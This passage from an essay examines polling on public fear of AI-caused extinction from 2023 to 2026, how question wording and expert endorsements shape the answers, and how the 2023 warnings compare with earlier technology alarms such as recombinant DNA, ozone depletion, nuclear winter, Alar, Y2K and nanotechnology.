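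The choice leaves out some reasonable positions. An executive may expect that stopping alone would only let a competitor get there first, and a danger ten years away may take that long to prepare for. A reader called Medo made a related point in a comment on *AI Risks*, an October 2023 essay on Schneier on Security by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders. Medo wrote that many forecasters now expected human-level AI within ten years, so people could worry about it without caring especially about the distant future.

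Schneier and Sanders divided the debate into three groups rather than into doomers and accelerationists: "doomsayers", "reformers" who worry about biased policing and hiring, and "warriors" who talk of competition with China and often have money at stake. The reformers' concerns were well documented and older than ChatGPT, but they don't obviously fit into a debate about whether to speed up or slow down AI development.

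Schneier and Sanders agreed with the reformers about present harms but thought a civilisation should be able to deal with more than one problem. Experiments have since tested whether warnings about extinction make people care less about bias or misinformation.

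## Public opinion and the influence of experts on it

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Their *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms* (2025) describes three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more in any case. The results may not apply to legislators, because their time is limited.

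The experiments also show that headlines can raise concern about extinction among people who have seen no new AI system. But participants answered soon after reading, so the effect may not have lasted. Polls from 2023 help show what happened to public opinion when such headlines appeared for months.

### Before and after the extinction statement

YouGov ran the largest of these polls five days after the pause letter became public (YouGov, 2023) and repeated the main question in November (YouGov, 2023). Rethink Priorities, a think tank, surveyed Americans in April and again within four days of the extinction statement. The AI Policy Institute paid YouGov to ask voters about the same statement in July. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel. The Hill's *6 in 10 view AI as threat to humanity’s future* reports on a Reuters/Ipsos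 poll from May.

| Poll and American sample | Date in 2023 | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the statement** | | | |
| YouGov, 20,810 adults | 3 April | Concern that AI will end the human race | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| YouGov, 1,000 citizens | 7–11 April | The same, for AI and eight other causes | 46% very or somewhat concerned about AI |
| Rethink Priorities, 2,444 adults | April | Single most likely cause of extinction | 4% chose AI |
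| Reuters/Ipsos | May | Whether AI threatens humanity's future | 61% yes, 22% no |
| **After the statement** | | | |
| Rethink Priorities, 2,407 adults | 2–3 June | Agreement with the extinction statement | 59% agreed, 26% disagreed |
| AI Policy Institute, 1,001 voters | July | Agreement with the extinction statement | 70% agreed |
| Pew Research Center | 31 July–6 August | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited |
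| YouGov, 1,989 adults | 20 November | Concern that AI will end the human race | 43% very or somewhat concerned |

The best comparison comes from a question YouGov asked in both April and November. Between those months, Hinton left Google, hundreds of experts signed the extinction statement and Britain hosted the Bletchley summit, yet the share of people who were concerned went from 46% to 43%. Chance could account for about two points in either direction, so a large rise is very unlikely. The share who were "not at all concerned" grew from 17% to 23%.

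Rethink Priorities found almost no change over a shorter period. The share of adults who worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives was about 71% in April and 68% in early June. A randomly chosen June respondent would be more worried than a randomly chosen April respondent 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no change.

Pew found that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in mid-December 2022, two weeks after ChatGPT's release, to 52% in August 2023. But the question didn't mention extinction, and GPT-4's release and every major warning of 2023 came between the two surveys.

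### What cue-taking predicts

Few people have worked out an opinion on AI and extinction, so many may adopt one from the politicians, experts and commentators they hear in the news. Political scientists call this elite cue-taking. John Zaller gave the best-known account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his model, people who notice a message accept it unless they recognise that it conflicts with their values or their party's position. When a pollster asks for their opinion, they answer from whichever accepted messages come to mind.

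Suppose 80% of people who follow the news closely hear the experts' warnings, compared with 20% of those who don't. If half of those who hear the warnings accept them, the experts sway 40% of the attentive group and 10% of the inattentive one. If one party's leaders then endorse the warnings and the other's reject them, attentive supporters of the two parties should disagree more about the warnings, while the views of inattentive supporters should hardly change.

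Under the model, concern should rise after prominent warnings. American polls show no such rise after Hinton's departure or the extinction statement. The pause letter may already have raised concern by 3 April, but YouGov's question has no earlier result for comparison.

British data fit the prediction better. Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction (YouGov 2023). The share who chose robots or AI rose from 5% in 2016 to 7% in February 2022, and then to 17% shortly after the extinction statement. No other cause became more popular over those last 15 months. However, ChatGPT came out in the same period, and Britons were no more likely than before to expect an extinction event in their lifetime.

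Some public caution about AI also predated the warnings. In a November 2022 MITRE/Harris poll listed by AI Impacts, 82% of Americans wanted AI to be regulated. *Preliminary survey results* (Dreksler, McCaffary et al., 2023) found that Americans and Europeans increasingly agreed that AI needed careful management.

If using AI counts as paying attention to it, attentive people were more concerned, as the model predicts. In YouGov's second April poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. The two groups were almost equally concerned about nuclear weapons. In late 2024, YouGov found that 36% of adults were concerned, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*

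But frequent users have also seen for themselves what AI can do, so the evidence-driven account predicts the same difference. Age may contribute too. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 or over. A better test would be to ask people which warnings they had heard.

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 70% of Donald Trump's voters thought AI could threaten humanity, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's. If people had taken their fear from scientists, Biden's voters should have been more worried, because Democrats generally trust scientists more than Republicans do. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) still found party differences in that trust in October 2025, although AI itself was not a polarised issue. Trump's voters may have listened to other people, such as Elon Musk, who signed the pause letter.

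The gap between the parties also depends on the question. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an August survey, 18% of Republicans and 12% of Democrats chose AI when they could name up to three likely causes of extinction. But 56% of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. In YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology’s effect*, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about "a technology" ending the human race. If either party's leaders had been giving a clear signal about extinction, the gap should have been more consistent.

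### How wording produces agreement

If people answer from whatever comes to mind, more of them will report concern about a danger when the question names it. In its second April poll, YouGov first asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race, without naming a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. It then named nine possible causes, and 46% were concerned about AI and 66% about nuclear weapons. Anyone who fears that nuclear weapons will end the human race also fears its end, so the first figure should have been at least as high as the others.

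Questions about pausing AI development show how much, or how little, an expert endorsement adds.

| Poll | What people learned from the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April 2023 | More than 1,000 technology leaders wanted a pause and feared "profound risks" | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | The same | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | The leaders' fears and their critics' reply | 60% | 20% |
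| YouGov, 7–11 April 2023 | Nothing about the letter | 57% | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Some technology leaders wanted a pause and others disagreed | 51% | 25% |

YouGov assigned the three versions in its second poll at random, so comparing them directly tests the effect of an endorsement. Support was four points higher in the version that mentioned the 1,000 leaders and their fears. With about 333 people per version, the true effect could range from a small reduction to an increase of about 11 points. The test also can't separate the effect of the leaders' authority from the effect of the reason they gave. A better experiment would present the same argument to everyone but attribute it to Hinton for only half of them.

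Support on the identically worded question fell by eight points in about a week, more than the difference between any two of the three versions. People may have been more favourable when the letter was in the news, but the question order and the population sampled had also changed.

Later polls mentioned expert support for a pause without testing whether it affected people's answers. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports that 67% of Americans favoured a pause, proposed by "some experts", until there were stronger regulations. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, published a similar result in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, where 64% wanted an immediate pause until advanced AI was proven safe. Both polls described a pause that would end once the danger had been dealt with, which most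 people will find hard to oppose.

The word "concerned" is ambiguous too. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people could use it to mean that extinction is likely, that it would be terrible, or that they feel anxious about it. In its April 2023 survey, only 9% of respondents thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, and 22% within 50. About 28% worried a fair amount or more in their daily lives about any negative effect of AI.

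The result was more alarming when Rethink Priorities asked people in June for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15% and the mean was 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and 13% of people answered zero. A newspaper could report the median, the mean or the most common answer as the public's estimate. Rethink Priorities warned that people who answer with a percentage may not grasp what it implies.

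Agreement with the extinction statement is even harder to interpret. The AI Policy Institute found 70% agreement and Rethink Priorities found 59%, but the two polls used different samples, so the difference does not necessarily mean that opinion changed between June and July. Not everyone who disagreed dismissed the danger. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that many thought other threats were more pressing, while 23.4% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction.

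### Asking without naming AI

Pollsters can ask people to name dangers without suggesting any. In summer 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years. It estimated that 9% of the public would mention AI, about half the 17% who had chosen it from YouGov's list the year before. In earlier surveys by the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, about 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch people mentioned AI in response to similar open questions.

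Climate change rose from 38% on YouGov's list to 58% in the open format, partly because nearly everyone filled in all three spaces, while YouGov's respondents chose about two causes on average. AI lost support even though the open format should have given it more. The simplest explanation is that many people find extinction from AI plausible when somebody suggests it but don't think of it themselves.

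Rethink Priorities offered another explanation, that people think of AI but don't say so because they fear looking silly. Its April 2023 survey of Americans had included a rough test for this kind of preference falsification. It asked respondents to guess how many Americans thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause extinction within ten years, on the theory that people who hide their own opinion will still report other people's honestly. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, while 9% said they held this opinion themselves. Some respondents may have been hiding their fear, but they may also have overestimated how many others were afraid.

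### Before and after a talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that a Harvard audience gave high estimates of the risk before the event and higher ones afterward. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. He then spent about 35 minutes discussing arguments for and against his position with Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department, and took questions from the audience. Of the roughly 180 people present, 89 completed anonymous surveys both before and after the event.

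| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean probability | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agreed with the extinction statement | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agreed with it | 73% | 85% |
| Average confidence in their probability, out of 5 | 2.72 | 3.02 |

Most people, 54 of the 89, kept the same estimate, while 29 raised it and six lowered it. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it. This fits the idea that people are easier to sway before they have firm opinions. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, who had thought hard about the question, barely changed their estimates in eight weeks.

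The Harvard audience heard an hour of arguments and could question the speaker, so deference alone can't explain the change. But they had chosen to attend a talk on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a 2024 survey, only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the extinction statement. Soares was both the speaker and an author of the study, which had no comparison group. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the talk. The study also counted a move from one middle range of answers to the next as 20 points, so a small change of mind could count as 20 points or not at all.

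### Polls from 2024 to 2026

The share of Americans concerned that AI could cause human extinction fell from 43% in November 2023 to 36% a year later. AI kept improving during that time, so new abilities can't easily explain the fall. Public attention had turned to the economic promise of AI by then, and fewer people may therefore have had extinction in mind when YouGov asked. YouGov (2025) later recorded a rise from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June, although the margin of error in the June poll was about four points.

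Gallup (2026) found a similar pattern with a broader question. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. But Pew's measure of concern about AI in daily life stayed between 50% and 52% from 2023 to June 2026. News coverage seems to have affected fear of extinction more than it affected unease about a technology people regularly encountered at work and at home.

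In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults about five predictions that might come true "at some point in the future". 53% thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, the highest figure for such an extreme claim in any of these polls. But majorities also thought the other four predictions likely, including that AI would never surpass human intelligence (61%) and that it would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it (63%). At least 24% must therefore have called both of these likely. The predictions had no deadline, and the published answers do not include "not sure", which 13% had chosen in YouGov's first poll of 2023.

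About seven months later, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported that only 27% of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. The gap between the two polls probably owes more to differences in their questions and samples than to a change in opinion. Only 6% of voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. The 25% in Jain's title are those who thought extinction likely but did not rank AI that high, which leaves about 2% who did both. That is about one in 13 of those who thought extinction likely, hardly more than the share among all voters. Their expectation of extinction had so little effect on their priorities that it was probably not a firm belief.

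### Whether the public influenced the elites

Hinton and Bengio did not cite public opinion among their reasons for alarm, and YouGov's first poll asked about a letter that experts had already signed. Politicians had more reason to care what voters thought. Rishi Sunak cited public anxiety as a reason for his response to the extinction statement. "People will be concerned by the reports that AI poses an existential risk," he said, and he wanted to reassure them. In a YouGov survey published the following week, 64% of Britons wanted realistic government plans for threats from robots and AI, up from 44% the year before. Sunak spoke before the survey came out, so it can't have prompted him, but he was right that people were concerned.

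Politicians can also use polls to defend a position they have already taken. In September 2026, Common Dreams reported that 68% of more than 1,300 likely voters supported a bill to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Data for Progress published the poll a week after Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill, so it cannot have led them to propose it, though it may help them win votes in Congress. Support for milder rules crosses party lines, according to the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

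Support on this scale puts little pressure on politicians while so few voters rank AI as a top issue. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that warnings of extinction are unlikely to build the public movement that would change this, and recommends talking about more concrete harms. If campaigners take that advice, voters' indifference will have changed which dangers the public hears about, even if campaigners fear extinction as much as they did in 2023.

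## Earlier waves of expert alarm about technology

Opponents of the 2023 warnings often argued from history. In his CSIS article, James Lewis called AI the latest in a series of panics, including fears of famine, overpopulation and peak oil, and said that all of them had proved wrong. He did not explain how he chose his examples, and he left out warnings about the ozone layer. At least one of his examples is doubtful. He rejected a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions because, by his count, Covid-19 killed 7 million people in three years. That figure includes only the deaths countries reported. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in the first two years.

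To make the comparison fairer, this section includes only cases with a named technology or product, public warnings by specialists, and a later record good enough to judge those warnings by. It excludes peak oil, which is not a technology or product. It also excludes the 1996 crash of TWA Flight 800, which Kuran and Sunstein use as an example of an availability cascade, because the fear of terrorism came mostly from rumours rather than from specialists. Two of the included cases only partly meet the third criterion. Nobody has fought a large nuclear war or built a self-replicating nanomachine, so those warnings have to be judged by later research instead of events.

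### Recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA combines DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to combine bacterial genes with those of a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist, heard of the plan and telephoned him, afraid that tumour genes would get into *E. coli*, a laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg postponed the work because he could not be certain that his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. By summer 1973 other researchers had put a working gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, and scientists at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to act.

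In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking colleagues to defer two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind would give bacteria new types of resistance, and the other would link animal virus genes to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria can exchange. Scientists everywhere observed the moratorium until about 150 of them met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975.

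The Asilomar meeting combined evidence with social pressure. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Fredrickson (1991) recounts that two British scientists presented evidence that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to pass its plasmids to other gut bacteria, but the debate moved too fast for people to consider such findings properly. On the third evening, lawyers described the lawsuits and government regulation that might follow, which made the scientists more determined to show the world that they could agree. The next day, Berg asked for a show of hands on a statement that allowed research to resume under strict rules. One participant protested that he could not support a statement without seeing its wording. Only four or five people voted against it.

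The first press reports were respectful, though unease about "human genetic engineering" was already widespread before the moratorium, as *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes. Public alarm grew later, and *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) traces how it reached the city government of Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some Harvard biologists objected to a planned laboratory, and worried scientists invited a city councillor to watch the university's review. The Boston Phoenix, a local newspaper, then ran a cover story in June 1976, and a secretary to the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, passed the article on to him. Vellucci had long enjoyed quarrelling with Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He held hearings, and the city stopped all recombinant DNA work for three months.

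None of the steps Scheffler describes involved a new discovery about the danger. A cascade brought the issue to the mayor, but the city then set up a board of residents to examine the evidence for themselves. The board recommended rules stricter than the national ones instead of a permanent ban.

In 1977 participants at another conference dismissed the fear that the laboratory strain would become dangerous, and the American authorities substantially relaxed the rules from the end of 1978. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Berg, 2004) reports that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of experiments without incident. Berg had an interest in defending a conference he organised, but this record suggests that the original fears were too great. It does not suggest that the scientists should have ignored them. Fredrickson warns against judging the decisions of 1975 by information nobody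 had at the time.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight would break them apart there and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet radiation. The manufacturers called the theory unproven, but newspapers and campaigners made the spray can a symbol of the danger. Few shoppers could have checked the chemistry, yet many Americans stopped buying aerosols before the United States banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans in 1978.

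Alarm about ozone depletion had faded by the early 1980s, when new calculations suggested smaller losses. In 1985, British scientists reported a seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica far worse than anyone had predicted. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limits ozone-depleting chemicals, in September 1987. Aircraft measurements from the same season confirmed that chlorine was responsible for the loss. Every country eventually ratified the protocol.

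The ozone warning is the clearest example of a justified alarm. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, levels of ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since around 2000, relative to levels before the hole appeared. A 2022 assessment projected that the ozone layer would recover by about 2066 over the Antarctic and by 2040 over most of the world.

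### Nuclear winter

Paul Crutzen and John Birks calculated in 1982 that smoke from a nuclear war could block out much of the sunlight. The following year the astronomer Carl Sagan and four colleagues published computer models in which the smoke cooled the interiors of continents to well below freezing, even in summer. Sagan had described the results in Parade, a magazine with millions of readers, almost two months before the paper appeared in Science. Scientists also presented them at a large public conference in Washington. Most readers therefore heard the conclusion before other specialists could examine the published work.

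In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider used a more realistic model of nuclear winter, which included the warming effect of the oceans, and found much milder cooling. The theory lost more credibility in 1991, when Carl Sagan warned that burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt farming across much of Asia, but the smoke stayed too low to have such distant effects. From 2007, Alan Robock and others used modern climate models and found that even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could cause severe cooling. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory replied in 2018 that much less soot would reach the upper atmosphere.

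Specialists agree that enough soot at high altitude would cool the planet, but they still disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would put there. The public learned nothing about that amount from the publicity in 1983.

### Love Canal and Alar

Between 1942 and 1953, a chemical company buried more than 21,000 tons of waste in Love Canal, an abandoned waterway in New York State. Builders later put houses beside it. In Kuran and Sunstein's account, frightening stories spread after the canal overflowed in 1976, and a resident, Lois Gibbs, organised petitions, protests and television appearances. The state's health commissioner called the site a "great and imminent peril" in August 1978, while the governor was fighting for re-election. In 1980 a study reported damaged chromosomes in 11 of 36 residents. Someone leaked the study to the press before scientists had reviewed it, and it made the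 front page of the New York Times.

The government moved more than 900 families away from Love Canal, and Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up waste sites, at an initial cost of $1.6 billion. Reviewers later rejected the chromosome study. The Environmental Protection Agency took 6,000 samples of soil, air and groundwater there and reported no evidence of contamination. Kuran and Sunstein concluded that nobody had shown that Love Canal posed a significant risk to anyone.

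Alar was a chemical that growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that the chemical would give cancer to about one in 4,200 exposed preschool children. The CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported the claim in front of a picture of an apple with a skull and crossbones, and the actress Meryl Streep joined the campaign. The group had sought to have many outlets repeat its message. Apple sales collapsed, costing growers in Washington State at least $125 million, and the manufacturer withdrew Alar from the American market.

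The EPA estimated the cancer risk at one in 111,000 and later reduced that to one in 250,000. For the same number of children, its final estimate would mean about 80 to 100 cancers, compared with the roughly 4,700 to 6,200 the group had predicted. That is still a lot of sick children for a chemical that mainly made apples look better and stay on the tree longer.

Other scientists have disputed both stories. David Rall and Philip Landrigan wrote in the Washington Post in 1998 that the case against Alar rested on solid science. The EPA had also announced that it intended to ban the chemical several weeks before the CBS broadcast, so the broadcast cannot have prompted the agency's original decision. At Love Canal, a 2011 study by state health researchers found more premature births than expected among children born in the area before the evacuation. This finding weakens the claim that the danger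 was imaginary, though it does not show that the waste caused the early births or that the chromosome study was right. Kuran and Sunstein relied heavily for their facts on a book by Aaron Wildavsky, a well-known critic of environmental scares. They say that their general argument does not depend on these examples, and they acknowledge that the risk from Alar was "nontrivial".

### The Y2K date problem

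Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year. In 2000, such a program might calculate the age of someone born in 1965 by subtracting 65 from 00, and get −65 instead of 35. Programmers had known of the problem for decades, but Peter de Jager's 1993 article "Doomsday 2000" in the trade magazine Computerworld did much to make it famous. Consultants, banks and governments repeated the warning, and some of the consultants earned money from repairs. Some journalists wrote of power cuts and falling aeroplanes.

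The United States spent about $100 billion on the Year 2000 computer problem, according to its Commerce Department. Failures still occurred. In Sheffield, England, for example, a hospital computer miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. But the predicted breakdown of essential services did not happen.

Experts were right about the Y2K software fault but disagreed about how much damage it would do. Countries that had prepared less, such as Italy, also escaped serious trouble, which suggests that others overspent. But the less prepared countries may have benefited from software that American and British engineers had already corrected.

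### Self-replicating nanotechnology

The engineer Eric Drexler warned in 1986 that microscopic machines able to copy themselves might turn the living world into "gray goo". The idea reached a much larger audience in April 2000, when Wired published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy wanted researchers to give up some work on nanotechnology, genetic engineering and robotics. He was not a nanotechnologist, and traced his unease to a conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He also repeated the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least a 30% chance of human extinction.

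Bill Joy's 2000 essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" warned that self-replicating nanomachines could consume the living world. Newspapers around the world reported it because of Joy's reputation, and Prince Charles's concerns about nanotechnology brought more headlines in 2003. Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering investigated, and in 2004 they reported no evidence that anyone would build such machines in the foreseeable future. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that they were physically impossible. Eric Drexler, who had described the danger in 1986, wrote that useful nanotechnology did not need them. Nobody had built one by 2026, so the warning was at least premature.

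### The cases together

| Alarm | Trigger | Endorsers | Role of the press | Response | Later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | New gene-splicing experiments | Leading molecular biologists | Respectful at first, then helped to spread local alarm | Moratorium, then safety rules | Danger much smaller than feared |
| Ozone depletion | A chemical theory, then the Antarctic hole | Atmospheric scientists | Made spray cans a symbol | American aerosol ban, worldwide treaty | Justified |
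| Nuclear winter | Models of smoke from burning cities | Sagan and other scientists | Told millions before the paper appeared | Debate about nuclear weapons, more research | Possible, but severity disputed |
| Love Canal | Overflowing chemical waste | Residents, state officials | Constant national coverage, leaked study | Evacuation, Superfund | Probably exaggerated, partly disputed |
| Alar | Early results of animal tests | Environmental group, celebrities | One alarming broadcast, many repetitions | Withdrawal from the American market | Real but small risk, size disputed |
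| Y2K | Two-digit years in software | Programmers, consultants, governments | Stories ranging from repairs to collapse | Worldwide repairs | Real fault, no collapse |
| Nanotechnology | Joy's essay | Joy and a few other technologists | Spread a vivid image of "gray goo" | Official inquiry | No such machine yet |

Endorsements and publicity spread all these alarms beyond the people who could check them. If this happens to nearly every well-known warning, it is weak evidence that any particular warning is right. For example, if 90% of justified alarms and 80% of unjustified ones spread this way, someone who gave an alarm a 10% chance of being justified should raise that estimate only to about 11% after learning that it had spread. If the two percentages were reversed, the estimate should fall to about 9%.

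### What the historical record leaves out

A warning can look false because people acted on it, so the verdicts in the table don't show that experts are right only about one time in seven. If engineers repair every dangerous Y2K bug before midnight, for example, nothing happens, and people may conclude that the repairs were unnecessary.

Researchers can sometimes estimate what prevention achieved. The Antarctic ozone hole varies with the weather, so a single year is a poor guide to whether the treaty worked. In 2025, the ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, about 27% below the 1990–2010 average (WMO, 2026). Yet the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade because an unusually strong ring of polar winds prolonged the ozone loss. It reached 10.5 million square miles, but would have been one to two million larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their 2000 level, according to NASA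 scientist Paul Newman in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). Newman could estimate this because he knew how the chemicals destroy ozone. For recombinant DNA, the evidence comes from what happened after the authorities relaxed the rules. There were still no accidents, so the early precautions cannot fully explain the good safety record.

These cases are also not a random sample. People are more likely to remember alarms that became famous or changed laws than a chemist's correct warning that led a company to quietly replace an ingredient. Authors then choose among the famous cases. Kuran and Sunstein chose theirs to illustrate regulation caused by social pressure without sound evidence, so most of them unsurprisingly look like false alarms. A book about ignored warnings on asbestos and tobacco would give the opposite impression.

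The historical record cannot include human extinction, because nobody would survive to record it. If humanity faced ten separate dangers, each with a 10% chance of causing extinction, it would have about a 35% chance of surviving all ten. Any historian alive afterwards would count ten alarms and no extinctions, just as if all ten dangers had been imaginary. Philosophers disagree about how much survival should reassure people in that position. Records of smaller disasters and near misses help in judging the risk only if the feared extinction would begin in a similar way.

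### How 2023 compares

In 2023 some of the people building AI warned the public about it. The closest precedent is recombinant DNA, where biologists warned about their own research. Paul Berg, one of those biologists, thought the public trusted them because they had "every incentive to be left free" to continue their work. AI executives had a similar incentive, which makes their warnings somewhat more credible. But the biologists stopped the experiments they were worried about, while the AI companies kept developing stronger models. The Future of Life Institute had cited the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA to show that a pause was possible. At the time of the conference, the National Institutes of Health funded most of the research and could withhold grants from anyone who broke its rules, but no single funder had that power over AI companies. Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach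 would work in disputes with strong economic interests.

ChatGPT also let people test for themselves what a language model could do, so they depended less on experts for evidence of its abilities. In the earlier alarms, people had used spray cans and eaten apples, but they couldn't see chlorine destroying ozone or tell whether an apple would give their child cancer. With ChatGPT, people still depended on experts for the argument that a more capable successor might kill everyone, because they couldn't test that by talking to a chatbot.

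Experts also agreed much less about how AI would cause harm than they had about ozone or Y2K. Atmospheric chemists knew which chemicals to look for over Antarctica, and a programmer could set a computer's clock forward and see what failed. The Forecasting Research Institute's worried and sceptical forecasters found no test that would come close to settling their disagreement about AI.

The AI warnings most resemble Bill Joy's warning about nanotechnology. Both concerned a machine that nobody had built, and experts disagreed about whether anyone could. But AI advanced faster. Companies released stronger language models within a year of the extinction statement, while four years after Joy's essay, engineers were no closer to building a self-replicating nanomachine that could consume the living world.
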